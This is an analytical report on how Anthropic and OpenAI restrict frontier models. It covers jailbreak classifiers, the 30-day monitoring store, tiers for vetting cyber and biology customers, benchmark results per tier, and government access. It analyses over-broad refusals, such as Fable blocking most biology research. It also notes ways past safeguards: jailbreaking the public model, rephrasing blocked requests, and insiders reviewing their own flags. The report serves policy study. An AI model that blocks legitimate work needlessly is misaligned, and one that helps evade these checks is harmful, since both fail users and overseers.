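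This is the company's reason for keeping 30 days of prompts and answers from both Fable and Mythos. The public version needs the rule too, because a successful jailbreak of Fable gives the attacker Mythos. The one-model design therefore subjects customers with no interest in hacking, such as a bank that wants help with spreadsheets, to monitoring meant to catch spies.

The rule affected only organisations that had arranged zero data retention. It changed nothing for businesses on standard terms, or for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Anthropic promised the affected organisations that its staff couldn't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log would record each access. Anthropic would automatically delete the data after 30 days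 unless the system had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

Those promises didn't satisfy many regulated firms. CX Today names the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, among the obstacles. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more practical objections. A company that lets another supplier hold its data has to notify all its customers and update contracts. It may also have to follow strict rules about who can see privileged legal documents, nonpublic information or drug safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers lack the training and clearance that the company's own staff have to review such material.

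Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced on 1 September, is Anthropic's attempt to keep monitoring customers without holding their data. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen logins and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any flag to the customer, whose own staff investigate it. More than 100 companies helped design the system, and every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system took part in the discussions.

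Customers control the records, but as The Stack points out, they still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. They also take on some of the cost. The cloud provider bills them for storage, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security teams that they will have to staff the queue of alerts.

Having the customer review its own flags should work well against stolen logins, since the bank wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It is weaker when the culprit works on the team that reviews the flags, or when the customer is the attacker, because Anthropic would then be relying on the culprit to investigate. Anthropic may also find its classifiers harder to improve. One purpose of the 30-day store was to find and reduce false blocks, and the company can't easily study examples that its staff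 aren't allowed to see.

The system was still in private beta in November, with Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe among its users. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention, and approved security customers who already have that arrangement can keep it for Mythos 5.2. Classifiers still check their requests, but nobody stores the data that Anthropic says effective detection requires. These customers are probably established companies and unlikely to be attackers, though criminals would have good reason to steal their accounts. Under pressure from customers, Anthropic allowed this gap less than three months after it introduced the rule and before the replacement safeguard was ready.

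### How many honest users to block

Attackers make up a tiny share of a popular model's users, so most of the people blocked by even an accurate classifier are harmless. Suppose attackers run 200 out of a million sessions. A strict classifier blocks 99% of the attackers' sessions and 4% of the harmless ones. A looser classifier blocks 90% of the attackers' sessions and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Invented case | Attackers' sessions blocked | Attackers' sessions missed | Honest sessions blocked |
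|---|---|---|---|
| Strict classifier | 198 | 2 | about 40,000 |
| Looser classifier | 180 | 20 | about 10,000 |

Switching to the looser classifier avoids blocking 30,000 sessions from honest users but lets 18 more attacks through. The switch makes sense if those attacks would produce clumsy malware, but it would be a terrible mistake if any of them would shut down a hospital. Even with the looser setting, about 98% of blocked sessions come from honest users, so a large number of complaints doesn't prove that a classifier is too strict.

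A more accurate classifier could reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic claims a similar improvement for Fable 5.2, saying its safeguards are just as robust as Fable 5.1's despite the 55% drop in blocks. Outside testers would need to run the same attacks against both versions to confirm this.

Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch. They are right that a block on OpenAI's models doesn't stop someone using a different model. But if the unguarded models are much weaker than Astra, the block still denies attackers something valuable, and OpenAI could help the researchers by approving more of them for Daybreak Red. As the open-weight models catch up, the block protects less and the researchers' complaint becomes stronger.

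Anthropic defends its broad blocks as a way to release Fable sooner. In April it said it would offer Mythos-level models to everyone only once it had strong enough safeguards. In June it said it wanted to release Fable safely and soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". On that account, the alternative for customers was a longer wait for Fable, not a version without blocks.

This defence works well for a law firm, which got a better model months earlier and rarely meets a block. The gene-therapy researcher gained little from the release but was no worse off, because she could already use Opus. But the defence was always going to weaken with time. Five months and two updates later, Fable still blocks most biology research, and the quick release no longer explains why. Once a rival sells a comparable model that will answer the researcher's question, it won't matter to her whether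 Anthropic's alternative was to release nothing.

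## Vetting cybersecurity customers and setting their tiers

A developer with a restricted version to sell has to decide who may use it. For cybersecurity, Anthropic and OpenAI have tried inviting organisations they already trust, asking applicants for evidence of their work, and approving people largely through automated identity checks. Each of these methods reaches more defenders than the one before it, but leaves the developer less certain about each customer.

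### Invitation, evidence or identity

Anthropic started by inviting organizations to join Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, Amazon Web Services, Google, the chipmakers Broadcom and Nvidia, the network company Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Lesser-known organizations brought the total to about 50 in April, and the June expansion raised it to about 200. The newcomers came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

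Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

An attacker can't easily pass for Cisco, so the developer knows whom it is dealing with. A short list of customers can also protect many people, since everyone who installs Microsoft's updates gets its repairs. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Anthropic's figures in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic thinks the real number is much higher, because only some partners answered its survey. But fewer than half disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so the count is a better measure of discovery than of protection.

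Invitation is far too slow to reach everyone who needs the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need them. It had just added about 150 members to Glasswing, eight weeks after the launch. At that rate, Glasswing would take about a century to reach 100,000 members.

Taking applications lets a developer find defenders it has never heard of. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began as a companion to Glasswing, offering vetted security teams looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models but not on Mythos. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the company merged the two on 6 October, and every tier now includes Mythos. Applicants have to document what they do, and Anthropic can check some of the documents against public registers.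 Reviewing applications takes staff time, and attackers can apply too, which they couldn't do when Anthropic chose the participants itself.

OpenAI planned to approve people at a larger scale through Trusted Access for Cyber, which was to rely on automated identity checks. In June, OpenAI described the program as the governance model for its Daybreak products. Checking a passport by software costs little, but it only establishes who someone is, so a criminal with a genuine passport would pass.

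OpenAI therefore adds monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations. It also tries to ensure that only the person it approved uses the account. Its June rule on phishing-resistant logins required individuals to turn on the setting announced in OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems resist phishing, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces Advanced Account Security, a new opt-in setting for ChatGPT accounts*. Since 1 September, every individual in Daybreak has needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves the owner is present.

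The programme now seems less automatic than OpenAI first suggested. OpenAI's help page for Daybreak warns applicants that "Approval is not automatic" and that a contract doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI considers the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which no identity check can measure. Customers also need a new approval at each step, from Daybreak Blue to Daybreak Red to GPT‑6 Cyber. Anthropic has moved from invitations to applications, so the two companies now admit customers in much the same way.

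### An application to Anthropic

The support page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the process in detail. As of early December, the tiers were these:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
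| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None set |

Suppose a penetration-testing firm with twelve staff wants Red Team Access. An administrator applies through Anthropic's Verification Portal, using the account the firm will use to run the model, because approval doesn't carry over to its other accounts. The account has to be an Enterprise or API account, since the cheaper plans qualify only for Defense Access.

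**Identity.** The firm gives its legal name, address and business registration number, along with details of the person applying. A researcher applying alone needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

**Evidence of security work.** The firm can qualify with one strong proof in its own name, such as a recent credit in the CVE list for finding a flaw, a recognised testing accreditation, or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. If it has none of these, it needs all of the following:

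- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months

A company that wants access for its own red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, is vetted differently. It must prove that it runs a serious security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for a year. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

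Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check at the source, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These rules make it hard to invent a firm quickly. They are less useful against a skilled attacker who is willing to wait, because most of the evidence proves competence, and no document can prove that a firm will attack only systems whose owners have agreed to it. For example, someone can earn a CVE credit by reporting one flaw while planning to exploit another.

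**Account security.** For Red Team Access, the firm attests that it has six controls:

- logins that resist phishing
- API keys, the codes that let software use the account, replaced at least every seven days
- accounts on the company's own email domain
- devices that the company controls
- limits on outgoing network connections
- background checks on staff

Specialized Access adds a single company login system and managed devices with malware protection. Defense Access requires only multi-factor authentication and weekly key replacement, but from 15 December Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins for that tier too and stop accepting long-lived keys.

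Anthropic can enforce some of this itself. Its console keeps a Red Team workspace inactive until the firm turns off API keys, which is stricter than the weekly key replacement in the application rules. Anthropic appears to take the firm's word on background checks.

Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than its two-week target "because of high demand". An applicant that already qualifies for Defense Access gets that access while it waits. If Anthropic rejects an applicant, it can apply again after seven days.

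The backlog delays revenue as well as defensive work, since waiting customers can't yet pay for the work they want to do. Anthropic could clear it by hiring more reviewers or by checking customers less. Hiring raises the cost of running the programme, and checking less would be dangerous for a tier that permits exploit development.

**Users.** Once approved, the firm creates a separate workspace, to which it can add only members of the team named in its application. Every account administrator counts towards the limit of 75. If the firm goes over, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

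The cap on logins won't affect a twelve-person firm, but a large bank may have to choose which of its testers get access. The cap leaves fewer logins for a thief to steal, though each stolen login still gives the same access. Even with the small cap on the top tier, 5,000 people will have the least restricted models if about 200 Glasswing members move into Specialized Access and each fills its 25 places.

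Defense Access is looser. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers every user on the account, including people who do no security work. Where customers can assign access individually, Anthropic advises them to give most employees none.

**Monitoring and removal.** Anthropic applies its data retention rule throughout the programme, with the same exemptions as for Mythos, and people review flagged conversations by default. It forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. If Anthropic sees violations, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. The customer firm needs separate approval before it uses the model for its own clients, and can lose access if it does so without approval.

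### What each tier blocks

Anthropic measured how much the safeguards change from one tier to the next. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a test of whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages under realistic constraints. The test has ten challenges. Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each, or 50 trials per tier, with the safeguards set as they would be for customers in that tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives these results:

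| Access | Trials that met a block | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, which represents Specialized Access, ETV Bharat reports. With Red Team Access it succeeded 68% of the time, so the safeguards in that tier did not lower its success rate on these challenges, and the 16 failures came from the limits of its ability.

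The match between 68% and 67.6% is less precise than it looks. Fifty trials can't produce a success rate of 67.6%, because that would be 33.8 successes, so Anthropic must have calculated the second figure from a different number of runs or in a different way. Also, 34 successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 54% to 79%, and the uncertainty is probably larger than that, since five attempts at the same challenge are likely to have similar results. The complete absence of blocks is better evidence than the success rate.

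Anthropic says Red Team Access still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or mass disruption, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. None of the ten challenges seems to have triggered those blocks, so we can't tell from the test whether they work.

With Defense Access, the safeguards interrupted 92% of the trials, but a person who is blocked can rephrase the request, or do that step with another tool and come back to Claude for the next one. An attacker with Defense Access might therefore get further than the model did in the test.

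For Red Team Access, protection against the kind of attack in this benchmark depends almost entirely on vetting and monitoring. If Anthropic approves the wrong firm, or a thief takes over an approved firm's account, no classifier will block the attack. Monitoring may catch the misuse, but perhaps only after the break-in.

Anthropic can decide on Defense Access in two days because a mistaken approval there does less damage than one for Red Team Access. Suppose that one approved organisation in 500 is hostile. Among 10,000 organisations with Defense Access, 20 would be hostile, but the safeguards would interrupt most of what they tried. Among 1,000 with Red Team Access, only two would be hostile, but they could have 150 users between them and would meet almost no blocks.

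Anthropic says the results give it confidence that it can share advanced cyber skills safely with more defenders. The Defense Access result supports that, but the Red Team Access result does so only if the vetting works, which the test didn't examine. Anthropic could provide some evidence by publishing how many applicants it rejects and how many approved customers it later removes. A better test would have outsiders submit fake applications to find out what it takes to get one approved.

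OpenAI's tiers have a similar jump between Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In August OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced attack work, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its public safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue made little difference because it removed the checks around the model, but the model itself still refused most requests.

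These percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counted requests its model would answer, while Anthropic counted operations its model completed. But at both companies, most of the automatic protection no longer applies to customers who reach the attack-testing tier.

### Who gets left out

Vetting gives a developer influence over competition between security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies' new power to help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview in April. A small rival without an invitation probably could not apply to use a Mythos model directly until October.

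The application rules still put small firms at a disadvantage. A consultant who works alone can't supply two certified testers, and would need a CVE credit or an accreditation instead. Meeting every listed requirement doesn't guarantee approval.

Independent researchers generally can't get into the higher tiers. Anthropic admits them only to Defense Access, which lets them confirm that a flaw is real but doesn't cover exploit development. OpenAI said in August that approved individuals could get access to Daybreak Red. By the end of November, individuals could no longer apply for it, though some had access as an exception.

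OpenAI has also made Blue less useful for individuals. Those approved for it get fewer refusals on GPT‑6 Sol and some earlier models. On GPT‑6 Astra and the newer GPT‑6.2 models, they get the same safeguards as the public unless they belong to an organisation with Red.

Foreign defenders have a further problem, because Anthropic may turn them down for reasons they can't change. In October, the support page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including its legal environment and the risk that someone would divert the capability or compel the organisation to hand over access. A hospital that met every other condition could still be refused because of its country's laws. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews each applicant for Specialized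 Access with the US government.

These are sensible concerns, since a security team can't protect its access from a government that can seize it. But by December Anthropic had removed the list from the page, so rejected applicants have less idea why they were turned down. The page now gives much more detail about the evidence for Red Team Access, which partly meets the demand Comcast's Elizabeth Chernow made in September for published rules.

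OpenAI argues for wide access because it expects attackers to use AI at much greater speed and scale, and says defenders have a narrowing window in which to prepare. It accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, but thinks the benefit of getting advanced AI to many defenders outweighs them. Attackers can also choose their targets, so if the largest companies repair their software first, criminals can turn to a small supplier that was not offered access.

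Anthropic explained its slower approach in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It considers direct access the most dangerous kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do that. Anthropic therefore gave direct access to a small group first, then built safeguards and offered other customers limited outputs before widening it.

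Limited patching capacity is another reason to go slowly. Anthropic said in June that verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws had become harder than finding them. If maintainers can't keep up with the reports they already have, thousands of new bug hunters would lengthen the queue without making much software safer. This concern doesn't apply to every defender. A hospital investigating a break-in doesn't add to the queue, and a company searching its own code can repair the flaws it finds.

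How quickly customers should be vetted depends largely on how soon attackers can get comparable tools elsewhere. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If that forecast is right, defenders have a short lead, and each month a legitimate defender waits for access uses up part of it. The forecast is therefore one of the better arguments against vetting slowly, and by October Anthropic was widening access considerably. According to NexPanamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, which reproduces part of the October announcement in Spanish, Defense Access is open to critical infrastructure operators of any size, such as regional hospitals and municipal utilities.

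Both companies also offer indirect access. Anthropic is working with security vendors to build Mythos into their products, and OpenAI lets approved partners use its cyber models in products and services for their own customers. A hospital that wants its software repaired may need nothing more. A small security firm gains less, because it may end up buying the capability from a larger competitor.

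### The dispute over Daybreak data

In late October OpenAI emailed members of its programme to say it would start training its models on their Daybreak Blue sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes the email, which users had reproduced in forums. From 29 November, OpenAI would use the content of sessions on personal accounts even if the user had switched off the setting that permits training. It said the change would also help strengthen its safeguards against misuse. The change did not affect business customers or sessions under zero data retention.

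The plan went back on an assurance built into the programme. Individual researchers had to turn on Advanced Account Security to get Daybreak, and this setting also turns off training on their data, as OpenAI acknowledged in the email. Researchers who had accepted its stricter login rules would lose that privacy protection.

Security researchers have unusually good reasons to care about this, because their sessions can contain a client's code, attack methods and unpatched flaws. If a model were trained on the details of an unpatched flaw, its output might later reveal them to someone else. OpenAI hadn't explained whether it would filter out such findings, how long it would keep the content or whether people would read it. It also hadn't told members whether the change covered Daybreak Red.

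OpenAI also has an understandable reason to want the data. Requests from vetted defenders are good examples of legitimate work that looks like an attack, so training on them could reduce false blocks. But the company could have asked for volunteers or paid for the examples.

Members objected immediately, Infobae reports, citing The Decoder. OpenAI then sent a second email promising an opt-out for Daybreak. As of 31 October, OpenAI hadn't explained in the published messages how the opt-out would work or when it would be available. It had updated its help page on data controls on 30 October, but according to two sites that Infobae cites, the page included neither a start date nor a way to opt out of training for Daybreak. The general privacy setting still applied outside trusted-access sessions, and one user asked on OpenAI's forum how to tell when a session counted as Daybreak.

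Suspicion from an earlier case made the reaction worse. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had uploaded drafts about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Soon afterwards, OpenAI presented its own proof and denied having trained on their data. Infobae's account does not contradict the denial, but researchers could easily imagine OpenAI training on an unpublished exploit they had uploaded.

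Some specialists said online that they would leave the programme. If many do, OpenAI will lose customers it has already vetted, and the people with the most sensitive findings will probably leave first.

According to the same email, individuals would also lose API access to Daybreak Blue from 20 November and could use it only through Codex. A researcher could keep API access and avoid the training change by moving to a business account, but someone who works alone may not have a business to register.

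## Vetting biology customers

Anthropic and OpenAI also vet customers for biology, where a mistaken approval could do far more damage than in cybersecurity and would be harder to fix. Both companies deal mainly with organisations. A security researcher working alone can get Defense Access from Anthropic, but a biologist without an institution has no obvious route to the restricted models.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

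When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it expected some biomedical researchers and companies to get restricted access within weeks. By late August it had enrolled the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it was developing with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Other biologists had to use Opus. Organisations can now apply to the programme for access to Mythos and to more permissive versions of Opus and Sonnet.

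Approval matters most to professional scientists. In August Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology blocks to let the model help with everyday health questions, coursework and clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A doctor interpreting lab results can therefore use the public version, but a chemist designing a drug needs approval to get an answer from Fable, the stronger model.

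Anthropic originally meant to lift the biology safeguards for approved customers, but it now describes the programme's safeguards as "refined" and "more permissive", which suggests that it still blocks some biology requests from them. Those presumably include the narrow set of bioweapons questions that Anthropic was blocking long before Fable.

Anthropic runs a related scheme that gives some idea of how it judges research. It offers scientists free credits, up to $50,000 per project, and puts each application through a biosecurity assessment to check that the work wouldn't speed up harmful uses. That assessment covers the project, whereas the cyber checks mostly cover the applicant.

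### OpenAI's GPT‑Rosalind

OpenAI trained a separate model for biology, as it did for cybersecurity with GPT‑6 Cyber. GPT‑Rosalind, introduced in April, specialises in biochemistry, genomics and protein engineering. Its first vetted customers included Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. It opened to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, with published prices from 5 October, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

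A company needs an Enterprise or Business agreement before it can request access, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that buying a subscription isn't enough. Labs at US universities can apply through a separate academic plan, but a university lab in Kenya would presumably need a business agreement.

OpenAI runs another programme for biologists who want to use its general models. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, an affiliation and the authority to apply for their organisation. Their research purpose must also fit the institution's mission. This test screens out implausible applicants with little effort, such as a marketing agency that wants help with viral proteins. A vaccine institute making the same request would easily pass, but so would someone inside it who was planning harm.

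Google DeepMind also vets users who want advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Why the cyber procedure doesn't carry over

A head start helps security teams because they can repair software quickly. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, its maker can often send a patch to every user within days. Responding to a new virus takes longer, because scientists would have to develop and test a vaccine and health services would have to deliver it, all while the virus kept spreading. A head start also helps vaccine makers less because they have to guess which pathogen an attacker will choose.

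One malicious user may be enough to cause mass harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer approves 500 organisations with 20 users each, and that one such user in 100,000 wants to start an epidemic. There is about a 10% chance that the programme has approved such a person. If the model gives that person a 1% chance of succeeding, and success would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000.

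Restriction can also lead to deaths, because patients may die waiting for drugs that a better model would have brought forward. If the programme in this example saved 5,000 lives by speeding up drug development, it would be well worth running. But if either probability were ten times higher, the programme would do more harm than good, and nobody knows these probabilities to within a factor of ten.

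A customer's affiliation is weak evidence of their intent. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could face trial. A scientist in that position would pass almost any check of identity, employer and skill.

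Anthropic may have had the same problem. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* reports that the company stopped multiple scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, more cautiously mentions examples where Anthropic's systems "could have been used" towards weapons development, and adds that the claim met some scepticism. If the people involved were working scientists, their credentials would have helped them pass vetting.

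Penetration testers can also show that the owner of a system has agreed to the attack, but nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone a virus might infect. So the AI developer has to judge the biology project itself, and legitimate projects can look alarming. Makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Anthropic points out that the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

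Biological misuse is easier to police in one respect. After the model has answered, an attacker still needs a laboratory, materials and probably months of work, so other people have chances to notice. The AI developer's monitoring may not make full use of that time. Anthropic stores prompts for 30 days, so it could miss a pattern spread across a year-long project unless something triggered a flag early.

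### What customers pay for

Most of the money in this market probably comes from drug companies, which want models that can design proteins, interpret data and plan laboratory work. OpenAI advertises GPT‑Rosalind for work with gene-sequencing data, reviewing scientific evidence and choosing the next experiment. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its own protein designers, and that nine of 14 protein targets in one study yielded strong candidates. These are a seller's claims about early-stage work, and most drugs fail later, in clinical trials.

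Universities want similar help but can pay less, and some users get access for free. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense Program, for example, gives free use of the model to people working on disease surveillance, epidemic modelling and other defences. Approving free users may do more good than selling to a drug company, but it adds to the programme's costs without bringing in revenue.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many life-science customers have applied, how many it has approved or how much they spend, so any estimate of demand is a guess.

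One of Anthropic's tests suggests that an approved customer might do almost as well with Opus 5.5 as with the restricted and more expensive Mythos 5.2. The test gave the models 24 hours to design binders from scratch. Binders are proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a molecule on a cancer cell. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. The previous restricted model, Mythos 5.1, scored 79.1%.

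Anthropic turned off the safeguards on Opus 5.5, so the 2.5-point gap doesn't measure what approval is worth. A customer without approval who asks Fable to design a binder probably gets an answer from Opus 5, and Anthropic's comparison leaves that case out. If Opus 5 scored 80%, customers would have little reason to apply. The block would then cost Anthropic little revenue, but it would also withhold little from an attacker. If Opus 5 scored 40%, the block would protect more and drive away more lawful work.

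Drug companies also have reason to hesitate because Anthropic may become their competitor. It has built its own biology laboratory, bought a startup called Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock and announced plans for early drug research, Business Standard reports. Anthropic says it will work in areas that traditional companies don't find financially attractive, and it promises to use stored prompts only for safety. Still, a customer has to trust a possible rival with unpublished designs. Anthropic exempts some security customers from data retention but mentions no such exemption for life scientists.

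### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds to judge how dangerous its models are in chemistry and biology. A model reaches CB‑1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. Several people who work on biological risk mentioned Aum Shinrikyo to The Irish Times. The cult killed 13 people with sarin nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, and they worry that AI could make such attacks easier for similar groups. A model reaches CB‑2 if it can replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to create a novel weapon.

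Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB‑1 but not CB‑2. It had teams use Mythos 5.2 on difficult research scenarios, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). In that scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

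The participants were judging how they would have done without help, which people are bad at. The low feasibility scores are better evidence, and they support Anthropic's conclusion. thezvi, who quotes these results, also agrees with it, but he complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have led it to a different conclusion. Each model does a little better than the last, and he doubts that this method would catch the first one that helps enough to matter.

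*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the previous model, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB‑2 but finds the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that in an automated test of RNA sequence design, human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. A model can look safer than it is if testers don't let it work long enough.

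The reviewers object most strongly to the lack of outside checks. Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other dangers but disclosed no independent assessment for chemical and biological weapons. It had earlier let SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, review the chemical and biological section of its February risk report, in what Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS* lists as the first external review of its kind. Repeating such a review for each major model would matter more as Anthropic approves more customers, because those customers will already have the restricted version if Anthropic's judgement turns out to be wrong.

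### Checks beyond the AI developer

Some proposals would add checks at later stages, so that less depends on the AI developer's decision about a customer. An obvious stage is the DNA order, because someone who designs a virus on a computer usually has to buy the DNA to build it. Suppliers use software to screen orders and verify buyers. In October 2025 researchers showed that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past the screening software in computer tests, though they didn't show that the proteins would be dangerous. Hindustan Times reports that screening companies had shipped fixes before the study appeared. An AI developer could require its biology customers to buy only from suppliers that keep their screening up to date.

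DNA suppliers still struggle to tell what an unfamiliar sequence is for. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them a record of how the customer designed it. Each design tool would log its steps and sign them with a key tied to the computer's hardware. The log would link each entry to the one before, so altering an old entry would break the chain. The supplier could then compare an order with its design record.

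According to the RAND paper, the technology is ready and the harder problems are institutional. Nobody yet runs the shared system, small labs would find the paperwork harder than large companies would, and few people are available to review the records. Even accurate records can't reveal a scientist's motive, because someone with bad intentions could log every step correctly and give a false reason for the work.

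Another RAND paper, *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), recommends that US agencies define objective criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful. AI developers could use these criteria to judge applicants' projects, and applicants would know in advance which projects would fail vetting.

US policy already makes lead scientists and their institutions responsible for spotting dangerous research, but it has a gap where AI models are most useful. The policy announced in July generally permits work done entirely on a computer, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern", according to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. A developer could narrow the gap by requiring an institution to sponsor each project, name everyone involved and answer for what they do. Anthropic's discounted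 plan for scientists has a mild version of this, since a verified head of laboratory can add the lab's other researchers. A sponsor who could lose access for the whole laboratory has good reason to watch its members, but this offers little protection if the head of the laboratory is planning an attack.

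## Governments as customers and as gatekeepers

A government can buy a restricted model, help decide who else gets it, or stop its sale. In 2026 the US government did all three with Anthropic's models, and its decisions sometimes conflicted. In June, for example, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Mythos 5. Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, then lost access to the model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

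### Governments as buyers

OpenAI sought government customers early. A week after it introduced GPT‑5.4‑Cyber in April, it demonstrated the model in Washington to about 50 people who work on cyber defence across the federal government, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports. It was also working with state governments to give them access. That same week it began briefing the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, so that allied agencies could pass OpenAI's vetting and sign up. Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* reports that the company then opened the programme to federal, state and local bodies that pass verification.

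A source told Axios that government applicants go through the same vetting as companies. That seems right, since a criminal could impersonate a town's water department as easily as a small business and would get the same model either way.

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, repeated to Gold the company's view that it shouldn't decide alone who gets its tools, and said it would take "some guidance from the White House". At that point OpenAI was offering to share the decision voluntarily.

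The NSA wants "access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in August. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. The type of access affects how well a developer can guard against misuse. Anthropic can monitor requests to its own service, but it would probably see little of how a copy on a classified network was being used.

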